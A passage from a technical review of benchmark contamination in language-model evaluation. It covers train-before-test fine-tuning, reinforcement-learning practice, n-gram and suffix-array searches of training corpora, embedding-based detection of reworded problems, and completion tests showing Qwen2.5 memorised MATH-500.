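| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without added practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without added practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models | ARC Challenge, options listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models | HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |
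| Newer and older models | MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

GSM8K questions have no answer options, so the case against memorisation is less direct there. Still, if memorised test items had accounted for most of the newer models' 19-point lead, fine-tuning on other problems should not have let the older models catch up, unless the fine-tuning data also contained test items or fine-tuning made the newer models forget what they had memorised.

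The main exception is the last row of the table, the hardest MATH problems. The gap there was small to begin with, because even the best of these models solved few of the problems, but it barely shrank after equal fine-tuning and remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice problems contained too little of the formula notation that MATH uses. They may be right, because they also suspected the format of MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options, and equal fine-tuning did remove most of the gap when they cut the options to four. They ran no such check for MATH, so the newer models may really have been better at hard mathematics.

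### Train-before-test as a procedure

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned equal fine-tuning into a routine that a tester can follow for any benchmark with a training split:

1. Set aside part of the training split as validation problems, unless the benchmark already has some.
2. Fine-tune every model on the rest, with the same number of passes and the same short list of learning rates.
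3. For each model, keep the version that does best on the validation problems.
4. Score that version on the test split, with the same prompt and grader for all.

They did this for 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then tested whether the models ranked in the same order on different benchmarks. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the fraction of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings.

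The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 with direct testing to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the multiple-choice MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement instead of uncovering it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected text written in 2025, after all the models had been released, and ranked the models by how well they predicted it before any fine-tuning. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the order seems to reflect something already present in the models. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51.

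Three limitations weaken the result somewhat. The team dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and this selection favours the method. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks agree more easily that a very large model beats a very small one than on which of two similarly sized models is better. Finally, agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that the shared ranking is the one a user needs.

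The amount of practice may also matter. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned different base models on the same data from one domain and measured how much each score rose for every tenfold increase in data. A model that started lower could overtake one that started higher if its score rose faster. A ranking after 1,000 examples may therefore differ from one after 100,000, so reports of train-before-test results should include the number of training examples.

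### Practice through reinforcement learning

For a benchmark without a training split, such as AIME, the tester has to choose other practice material, and this choice can greatly affect the score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets. Its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

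That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to quote the score itself. Its effect on rankings is less clear, because train-before-test gives every model the same data, so a poor dataset might lower all the scores together. The limit of 1,000 examples was also far below the 600,000 that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used.

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one problem with a known answer. For MATH-500 it works as follows:

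1. The model writes 32 solutions to a single easy problem. Solutions with the correct answer earn a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make better-than-average solutions more likely. After many repetitions the model has learned what kind of output the test requires.
2. The model then works through the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. It writes 32 solutions to each, and the most common final answer stands in for the correct one. Solutions that agree with it earn the reward.
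3. The tester scores the trained model against the real key, averaging over 32 new solutions per problem.

In the earlier ferry example, the second step would reinforce 828 because it was the most common answer. If the wrong answer, 756, had been more common, the step would have reinforced that instead. The method therefore moves a model's single-answer score roughly towards its majority-voting score.

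The first step matters most when the task is unfamiliar. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a small general model trained with only the second step ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because answers that all agree earn the full reward even if they are wrong.

Training on test questions is contamination under the wider definition, although here the tester does it openly and to every model. To check whether models were merely fitting those particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The method was also faster than supervised practice. For one small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as a direct test, while fine-tuning on the two large collections took 32 times as long.

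### What happened to the gains from fine-tuning

Many papers start from a base model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, apply a new training method and report a large gain in mathematical reasoning. Wang and Heckel gathered several of these fine-tuned variants, whose published scores averaged 27.07 points above the base model's. After they trained every model, including the base, on the task with reinforcement learning, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat some of the variants. They conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

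Part of the change may come from differences in test setup. The "before" scores came from the original papers, which may have used different prompts and limits, while the "after" scores all came from one setup, which could have narrowed the gap by itself. A similar comparison on a Llama model suggests how much format can matter. Its base version had a published MATH-500 score of 0.6%, against 50.0% for the fine-tuned version. After practice, the two scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The base version improved this much with one labelled example and no other answers, so it must have had most of the necessary skill already.

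Even on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, the fine-tuned Llama kept some of its lead after practice, scoring 12.5% to the base model's 9.6%. The gap shrank from 14.6 points to 2.9, but the fine-tuned model still solved nearly a third more problems.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models also kept a consistent advantage. Their developer trained them on solutions written by a much stronger model, a technique called distillation. Wang and Heckel take the advantage as a sign that distillation can add reasoning ability that practice at the task does not. The true advantage may be larger than they measured, because they cut answers off at 3,072 tokens and these models tend to write long solutions.

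### Could the base model have remembered the answers?

Qwen2.5-Math may have seen MATH-500 problems during training. If so, practice might help the base model by bringing out answers it had memorised. Its fine-tuned variants would have inherited those answers, so all the scores would end up close together, as Wang and Heckel found. Their half-and-half check does not rule this out, because a model could have memorised both halves.

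AIME 2025 is a better test because the exam took place after Qwen2.5-Math was released, so the base model cannot have seen its problems in pretraining. Wang and Heckel report that the variants' advantage largely disappears on four benchmarks, including AIME 2025. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

This is still weak evidence. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the paper shows the scores only as bars, without numbers. The models had also just practised on those questions and the 2024 ones, with no half held out as there was for MATH-500. A real difference of several points between the base model and a variant could easily go unnoticed. The result supports the claim that much of the 27-point gap was due to unfamiliarity, but not the stronger claim that these training methods add no reasoning ability.

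Memorised test items are a general problem for train-before-test, because giving every model the same practice does not remove them and may make them easier to recall. Measuring how fine-tuning changes the effect of leaked items requires a separate experiment. Testers should therefore also check for overlap with the training data, or use problems published after the models' training cutoffs.

### When to use which score

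A train-before-test score suits a company choosing a base model to adapt, or a developer deciding which of several pretraining runs to continue. Someone choosing a finished product needs the direct score, because a model that does well as released is more useful to them than one that does equally well only after training on 600,000 exercises. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

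Fine-tuning is often not an option, because many newer benchmarks have no training data and some commercial providers make it hard to fine-tune their models. Where it is possible, using identical settings for every model can be unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, got worse when fine-tuned at the study's standard learning rate, so they had to use a lower one for those models. Zhang and colleagues' routine deals with this by using a validation step to choose whichever of the listed rates suits each model.

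### Pretraining with a benchmark in mind

It can still be reasonable to train a model for the tasks that benchmarks test. Developers want models that can solve word problems, and text that teaches this is useful training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, argues that data selection always has a target, because developers keep adjusting their filters until benchmark scores go up. Its method makes the target explicit by comparing a sample of 10 million web documents with the training examples of chosen benchmarks. Any document that closely resembles at least one example gets a high score. A small classifier learns to predict these scores and then picks documents from the whole collection.

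Aiming at ten standard benchmarks in this way, none of them a dedicated mathematics test, gave the same accuracy as established filters with 35% to 55% of the compute. The gain does not seem to depend on test-set overlap, since removing it from one of the two document collections changed the average score by only 0.2 points. The researchers did not do this for the other collection, which contains machine-reworded text that their matching method could not catch.

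In the cleaned collection, the model aimed at the ten benchmarks averaged 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on data from a standard filter. But it did worse on 39 other benchmarks, averaging 44.2% compared with the standard model's 46.3%. A model aimed at those 39 instead scored 65.0% on the original ten, slightly above the standard model.

When developers choose training data with particular benchmarks in mind, the model can really improve at those tasks while its scores overstate its general ability. Developers can address this by naming those benchmarks and also reporting scores on others that did not influence their choice of data.

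## Searching training data for benchmark problems and solutions

Anyone with a model's training data can search it for test problems. Others can search a public corpus as a stand-in, which shows what a developer was likely to collect but not what a particular model trained on. The standard method looks for runs of text shared by a test item and the corpus. It misses nearly all reworded copies, though it finds word-for-word ones well, so a thorough search needs a second stage that compares meaning.

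### The steps of a text search

1. Decide whether to search for the questions, the solutions or both.
2. Normalise the test items and the corpus in the same way, so that differences in capitals, spacing or notation don't hide a match.
3. Cut each item into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens.
4. Look up every n-gram in the corpus.
5. Score each item by the share of it that matched or by its longest match.
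6. Choose a threshold above which an item counts as contaminated.
7. Read a sample of the hits, with the text around them.

Searching for questions usually works better than searching for answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched only for questions, because an answer may be a single number that appears on many unrelated pages. They had a language model classify the matches from 24 benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered collection of web pages, 83% of the matched questions appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, and 11% appeared with no answer. In an unfiltered web crawl from January 2025, 30% appeared with no answer. Few of the matches came from mathematics benchmarks, so these shares may not apply to them, and anyone checking one should read the text around each match to see whether it includes the solution.

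Written solutions are worth searching for separately, because a search for the problem text can miss them. An answer key may refer to a problem only by its number, and a copied solution may follow a reworded question. But a search for the official solution will miss the different solutions that people post on forums.

The search should cover post-training data too. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in the reinforcement-learning data of the open model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

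Normalisation needs more care in mathematics than in prose. Programs often convert text to lower case and delete punctuation, but deleting symbols makes *x* + 1 and *x* − 1 identical. Leaving formulas untouched can hide matches, since LaTeX, the usual markup language for mathematics, has several ways to write the same fraction. A sensible compromise is to convert common LaTeX forms to one plain notation and keep the operators. Numbers should also share one format, so that 1,180 matches 1180. A second pass can replace every number with a placeholder to find copies in which only the numbers differ.

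### Counting matches for one problem

The ferry problem from earlier has 32 words after punctuation is removed. A text of *L* words contains *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams, so the problem has 20 13-grams and 25 8-grams. The table shows how many of these n-grams appear in each of the three kinds of copy.

| Copy in the corpus | 13-grams shared | 8-grams shared | Words covered by shared 8-grams | Longest shared run |
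|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 20 of 20 | 25 of 25 | 32 of 32 | 32 words |
| Reworded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 words |
| Numbers changed | 1 of 20 | 7 of 25 | 21 of 32 | 13 words |

In the copy with new numbers, only the 4th, 13th and 19th words change, leaving unbroken runs of 3, 8, 5 and 13 words. Only the last run is long enough to contain a 13-gram, "cars on each crossing how many cars does it carry in a week". If the problem had ended "in total" instead of "in a week", that run would have been one word shorter and the 13-gram search would have found no match.

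The same copy gets different scores under different rules. Only 28% of the 8-grams match, but those matches cover 66% of the words, and the longest match covers 41%. A threshold of 50% would flag the problem only under the rule that counts all the words covered. Some programs also allow a few mismatched words within a match. Allowing three would make the whole ferry problem a single match, and so would replacing numbers with placeholders.

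A small edit can remove most of the evidence of overlap. If one word near the middle of the original is changed, 13 of its 20 13-grams no longer match.

### Short questions and stock phrases

A 13-gram search cannot find a question of 12 words or fewer, however many copies the corpus holds, because the question contains no 13-grams. Questions this short are common in mathematics. For example, the MATH test problem "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" has nine words. A program that reports such questions as clean has not checked them.

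Shorter n-grams solve this but produce more chance matches. For example, *Infini-gram mini* found the complete benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?" among unrelated sentences on a web page. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, uses 8-grams and requires short items to match more closely than long ones.

Long n-grams can also produce false matches, because contest problems share stock phrases. Many AIME problems end with some version of "can be written as m/n where m and n are relatively prime positive integers find m+n". This phrase has 16 words and therefore four 13-grams, so a rule that flags an item for one shared 13-gram will flag any such problem if the corpus contains another with the same ending. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) reports that "Express your answer as a common fraction" appears 6,519 times in the training corpus of the open model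 OLMo 2.

False matches in word problems tend to be everyday fragments, such as "to make every square inch of the" from GSM8K (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*). Several fragments from unrelated documents can together cover much of a problem that appears nowhere in the corpus. Scoring only the longest match avoids adding these fragments together. *K2-Horizon* instead gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones.

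### Finding exact strings in trillions of tokens

A developer who needs to check the corpus only once can instead index the benchmarks, which are much smaller. *K2-Horizon* stored the n-grams of 208 benchmarks in a lookup table and checked every training document against it. An index of the corpus is more useful to people who want to keep running new searches, including outsiders studying public data.

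Infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, introduced, uses a suffix array for this. A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "to be or not to be", numbering the words from 0 to 5, the sorted list looks like this:

| Position | Text starting there |
|---|---|
| 5 | be |
| 1 | be or not to be |
| 3 | not to be |
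| 2 | or not to be |
| 4 | to be |
| 0 | to be or not to be |

All occurrences of a phrase are in one block of the list. "To be" occupies the last two rows, so it occurs twice. To find each edge of a block, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the edge, and repeats. Finding an edge among a trillion entries takes about 40 steps. The index stores only the positions and the original text, because the program can read the words from the text when it needs them.

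The full index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the list. Liu and colleagues indexed four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. On one with 1.4 trillion tokens, counting an n-gram of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average. At that speed, checking a thousand questions with 20 n-grams each would take under seven minutes.

Infini-gram mini saves disk space by using a compressed structure called an FM-index. For each entry in the sorted suffix array, it stores the character that comes just before that point in the text. Characters that precede similar text tend to be the same (the letters "he" often follow a "t"), so the stored sequence has many repeats and compresses well. The program searches backwards through the query, first finding the block of entries that start with the last character, then narrowing it to those preceded by the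 second-to-last character, and so on to the start of the query. It keeps only every 32nd position from the suffix array and works out the others when it needs them.

Infini-gram mini's index is 44% of the size of the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. This smaller index is slower to search. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes up to 0.4 seconds, and a string of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. Infini-gram mini is also poor at finding documents that contain two given strings, which the original infini-gram does efficiently, so the original is more convenient for checking whether a question and its solution occur together.

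### Contamination rates in public web data

Infini-gram mini's developers publish contamination rates for 24 benchmarks. For each question, they take the 50-character string that starts at each word and calculate the share of these strings that appear anywhere in the corpus. They call a question "dirty" if the share is at least 80%, "suspicious" if it is from 20% to 80%, and "clean" if it is lower. For large test sets, they check a sample of 1,000 questions.

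The table shows the percentage of dirty questions in each mathematics set, as listed in Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. The Pile is a mixed collection from 2020, and DCLM-baseline contains web text up to 2022. The other rows are separate crawls by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, labelled by year and week. MGSM has 250 GSM8K problems in several languages.

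| Collection | GSM8K | MGSM | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| 2025-05 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| 2025-08 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| 2025-13 | 6.9 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| 2025-18 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| 2025-21 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| 2025-26 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.3 |

The GSM8K rate rises from 0.7% in one crawl to 74.2% in the next and then falls to 7.3%. The second crawl probably happened to include a few pages that reproduce most of the test set. A sudden burst of interest in the problems is an unlikely explanation, because they had been public since 2021. A developer who trains on many crawls therefore cannot conclude much from a low rate in one of them, since another may contain most of the test set.

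The two older collections have zeros for AIME 2024 because they predate the contest. The 40% in two later crawls is 12 of the 30 problems.

These rates probably understate contamination in mathematics. The search requires every character to match, including its case, and web pages often store formulas differently from the benchmark files. Common Crawl is also unfiltered, and a developer who filters it for mathematical pages may well keep those that contain the problems.

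### MATH-500 in OLMo 2's training data

OLMo 2's developers published its training data, so Anand could use infini-gram to search the whole corpus. Anand took 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough and searched for an exact match. Of these 346 problems, 183 (53%) had a match, and the typical matching passage occurred three times. The other 154 problems were too short to check this way.

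A 15-word window might match a different problem with similar phrasing, so Anand repeated the search with 25 words, where a chance match is very unlikely. The second search found matches for 77 of 219 problems, or 35%. The other 15-word matches may still be real despite this lower rate, because the second search covered only longer problems, and a longer window is more likely to include a small formatting difference that prevents a match.

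Only 8.1% of the 15-word windows and 6.8% of the 25-word windows appear in DCLM-baseline, the web text that OLMo 2 also trained on. Most of the matches must therefore come from elsewhere in the corpus, and Anand attributes them to its mathematics-focused data. This suggests searching mathematics collections first, especially those built from contest problems or existing exercise sets. A search limited to general web text would have found 28 of the 183 problems.

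Even within one corpus, the measured contamination rate depends on the matching rule. Infini-gram mini's bulletin lists 3.2% of MATH-500 as dirty in DCLM-baseline, while Anand reports 8.1%. The bulletin's rule requires nearly the whole question to match, whereas Anand's requires a match of 15 words from the middle and leaves out short problems.

Anand searched only for questions, so the results don't show how often solutions appeared with them. Anand was testing Olmo 3, but its corpus had no index, so Anand instead searched its predecessor's data for possible sources of exposure.

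### Finding reworded problems

Some searches allow small differences in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extends the suffix-array method by representing each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. The program matches phrases in which each word is identical or similar to the one in the query, and it can skip or insert minor words. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds in most cases, but its index takes 21.6 terabytes, about twice as much as infini-gram's for the same text.

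On 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, exact matching flagged 338 and the softer search added 36. Yoneda and colleagues read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. Eleven of these were copies with different numbers. For example, one MATH problem asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and the corpus contained the same question with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. The softer search still compares texts almost word by word, so it would miss the reworded ferry problem.

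To find a copy like that, a program has to compare whole passages by meaning. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, do this in two stages:

1. A model turns every test item and every training passage into a vector, called an embedding. For each test item, the program retrieves the *k* passages with the most similar embeddings. Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
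2. A strong language model reads each retrieved pair and judges whether the passage is a reworded copy of the test item.

The second stage is necessary because no single similarity threshold works for every subject. Yang and colleagues tested this on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. For each subject, they made 100 pairs of an original question and its reworded version, and 100 random pairs. They did the same with Chinese translations. The table gives F1 scores, here on a scale of 0 to 1.

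| Method | Algebra, reworded | Algebra, Chinese | US history, reworded | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings, threshold 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings, threshold 0.5 | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embeddings, then a judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The judge was the only method that worked throughout. But half the pairs in this test were real copies, while nearly all candidates in a real search are not, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false matches than true ones.

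On real data, the method found reworded versions of 79 of the 5,000 MATH test problems in MATH's own training split. For example, the test problem about three-digit multiples of 11 appears in the training split as "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" So even a developer who trains only on the permitted split exposes the model to close variants of 1.6% of the test problems. The method also found reworded versions of 769 test problems (15.4%) in MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics exercises for fine-tuning that draws on MATH.

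### What the second stage costs and where it goes wrong

The number of judgements is the number of test items multiplied by *k*, regardless of the size of the corpus. Checking the full MATH test split takes 5,000 judgements with one candidate per problem and 500,000 with 100 candidates.

Embedding the corpus usually takes most of the computing time. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data, which took about two days on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, embedding the 46 terabytes that infini-gram mini covers would take almost a year on the same machine. To limit the computation, they embedded all of the post-training data but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data. This seems a reasonable way to divide limited computing time, although a sample will miss most copies that occur only once or twice.

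Checking only the most similar passage also misses duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The most similar passage was a duplicate for 28.4% of the problems, but 75.9% had at least one duplicate among their top 100 matches in each dataset. They defined duplicates broadly, including passages that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea. Under that definition, a search for mathematics problems might count a textbook's explanation of a theorem as a duplicate of every problem that uses the theorem.

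The judge, a version of Google's Gemini 3, was checked against 190 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs. Where one problem contained the other, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of those from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. It wrongly marked up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

That last figure matters more as *k* grows. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching pairs and its errors are independent, a clean test item with 100 candidates has a 63% chance of at least one false match. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should remove many errors. Anyone reporting the share of test items with at least one match should do the same, then read some of the pairs that pass the recheck.

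No judge can settle whether a copy with changed numbers counts as overlap. Yang and colleagues found a pair of problems like this within GSM8K, one in the training split and the other in the test split. The practical approach is to report such pairs separately from reworded copies with the same numbers.

### Judging an overlap metric by its effect on scores

So far, *n*, the scoring rule and the threshold have been chosen based on what looks sensible. Singh and colleagues propose an empirical test, the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM), which assumes that a good metric flags items on which the model benefited from the overlap.

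For a given metric and threshold, the tester splits the benchmark into flagged items and a clean subset. The estimated performance gain is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean subset. Suppose a metric flags 20% of the items, and the model solves 90% of those and 80% of the rest. The overall score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82% and the clean score is 80%, so the estimated gain is 2 percentage points.

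ConTAM repeats this at every threshold and plots the gain against the share of items flagged. The metric flags more items at lower thresholds. If the gain keeps rising as the threshold is lowered, the model also does unusually well on the newly flagged items. If the gain falls, the metric has probably started to flag harmless overlap such as stock phrases.

Singh and colleagues choose the threshold with the largest z-score, which is the gain divided by a standard error, σ/√*N*. Here σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole benchmark, and *N* is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is about 0.38. With 1,000 items in the benchmark, the standard error is 1.4 points and the z-score is 1.5, below the usual cut-off of about 2. With 5,000 items, the z-score is 3.3.

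This formula is conservative because it does not account for the clean subset being part of the benchmark. Comparing the 200 flagged items directly with the 800 clean ones gives a difference of 10 points with a standard error of about 3, so the z-score is 3.3 even with 1,000 items. Some caution is still justified, because trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes a large z-score more likely by chance.

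Singh and colleagues tested four metrics of training-data overlap on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models, three Pythia models and the data each family was trained on. Two metrics measured the share of n-grams or tokens that matched, a third extended matches past small differences, and the fourth used only the longest match. Only the longest-match metric showed a significant gain in scores from overlap on GSM8K or MATH. The gain appeared for all four Llama models on GSM8K and three of them on MATH, but for none of the Pythia models, which may have been too weak to benefit.

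N-grams of eight tokens generally worked better than longer ones. Requiring an n-gram to occur several times in the corpus made the results worse, since even a single occurrence could be associated with a higher score. Allowing mismatched words made little difference, because it raised the scores of most items without changing their order much.

### Why the clean-subset comparison can mislead

The 2-point gain in the example measures the effect of contamination only if the flagged items are as hard as the others. Easy problems may well be more common on the web, because textbooks and worksheets repeat them. If a model with no exposure would also have solved 90% of the flagged items and 80% of the rest, contamination added nothing, but the calculation still gives 2 points.

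Difficulty can also hide an effect. If the flagged items are famous contest problems that an unexposed model would solve only 70% of the time, exposure raised the score on them by 20 points and the overall score by 4. The comparison would show only half of each increase.

ConTAM is especially prone to the first error because it prefers whichever metric and threshold produce a clear gain. Singh and colleagues warn that searching through unsuitable metrics could select one that simply flags easy items. Their GSM8K results give some reason for concern, because the best thresholds were between 0.10 and 0.12, low enough to flag a problem when its longest match covered about a ninth of it. One question about 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles scored 0.115 because the training data contained a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models solved it, but the two smaller ones did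 not. Singh and colleagues think such matches are probably meaningful, but everyday wording might also make a problem both easier to understand and more likely to match the training data.

A tester can reduce this problem by comparing items of similar difficulty, for instance within each of MATH's five levels. The tester can also score a reference model that did not train on the corpus. If that model also does 10 points better on the flagged items, difficulty is the more likely explanation. If it does equally well on flagged and unflagged items, exposure is more plausible, although the reference model's own training data may contain the same problems.

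## Testing a model whose training data is closed

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on benchmark items. Some tests need only the text a model writes, which any chat service returns. Others need the probability the model gives to each token, which usually requires downloadable weights. Both kinds compare the model's behaviour on benchmark items with an estimate of how a model that had not seen them would behave, and many of their errors come from a poor estimate.

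### Finishing a problem from its first part

In partial-prompt completion, the tester gives the model the start of a problem as plain text and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and scored the continuation by exact match and ROUGE-L. Exact match requires the model to reproduce the rest word for word. ROUGE-L gives partial credit based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the continuation and the original, and equals 1 when the two are identical. They also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer to the problem.

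A model that reproduces a long, unpredictable ending has very probably trained on the question. But a short ending may be easy to guess, and a model that trained on a reworded copy may not reproduce the original. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each MATH problem and kept the best of 16 continuations. The average ROUGE-L was 0.62 for the original wording and 0.27 for paraphrases.

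### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The best-known result from this test is for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which many researchers used in 2025 to study reinforcement learning. The table shows Wu and colleagues' figures for the percentage of problems that each base model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. AMC contains problems from the contests that precede AIME, and LiveMathBench is a set released in May 2025.

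| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Guessable endings cannot explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rate on MATH-500, because Llama completed only 3.8% of the same problems. Qwen's rate fell to zero on problems published after Qwen2.5's release, which also fits memorisation. Even when given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 39.2% of the problems.

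It is harder to tell whether the model also memorised the answers. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly, almost the same as the share of problems whose text it completed exactly. Wu and colleagues take its orderly solutions as a sign that the training data included written solutions too. But a strong mathematics model that recalls the full question can then work out the answer, so the test is much better evidence of exposure to the questions than to the solutions.

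### Why random rewards seemed to help

The Qwen2.5 result bears on a puzzling finding in reinforcement learning. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, while Llama gained little or nothing. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose both when a coin flip decided the reward and when the reward went to solutions that matched a common wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eventually got worse under both schemes.

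A coin flip carries no information about mathematics, so any gain must come from something the model could already do. Much of the gain came from formatting. The test used a chat template that the base model had not trained on, which lowered its starting score. Training mostly raised the score to what the model achieved without the template. Wang and Heckel similarly found that practice removes much of the apparent gain from new training methods.

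Wu and colleagues attribute the underlying effect to memorised answers and describe how random rewards could bring them out. The training algorithm, GRPO, limits how far a round of updates can move a token's probability, in their example to within 20% of its starting value. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel on average inside that range, and outside it only pushes back towards the range remain. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so on average training can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets no such one-sided push. Random rewards therefore reinforce tokens that already have a very high probability, which would include those in memorised answers.

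It would also include methods that the model has mastered. Shao and colleagues had similarly suggested that random rewards strengthen useful habits such as reasoning in code. To separate memory from skill, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the five-step and ten-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

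They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in ways other than whether the model has seen them. The new answers are long decimals, so the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses. The model's token predictions were also less confident, and they report that random rewards do little when confidence is low, whether or not a problem has leaked. A closer comparison would apply random rewards and then test on new contest problems. Contamination of MATH-500 in Qwen2.5 is well supported, while its role in the random-reward gains is plausible but less certain. In either case, a gain that appears only for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a training method improves reasoning.

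### How often completion tests go wrong

Anand measured the errors of partial-prompt completion on seven small, open, post-trained models. The test flagged a problem if the continuation had a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems flagged for four of the models when the prompt was the first 60% of each problem. DeepSeek trained the two R1-Distill models in the audit by distillation, starting from Qwen2.5-Math.

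| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

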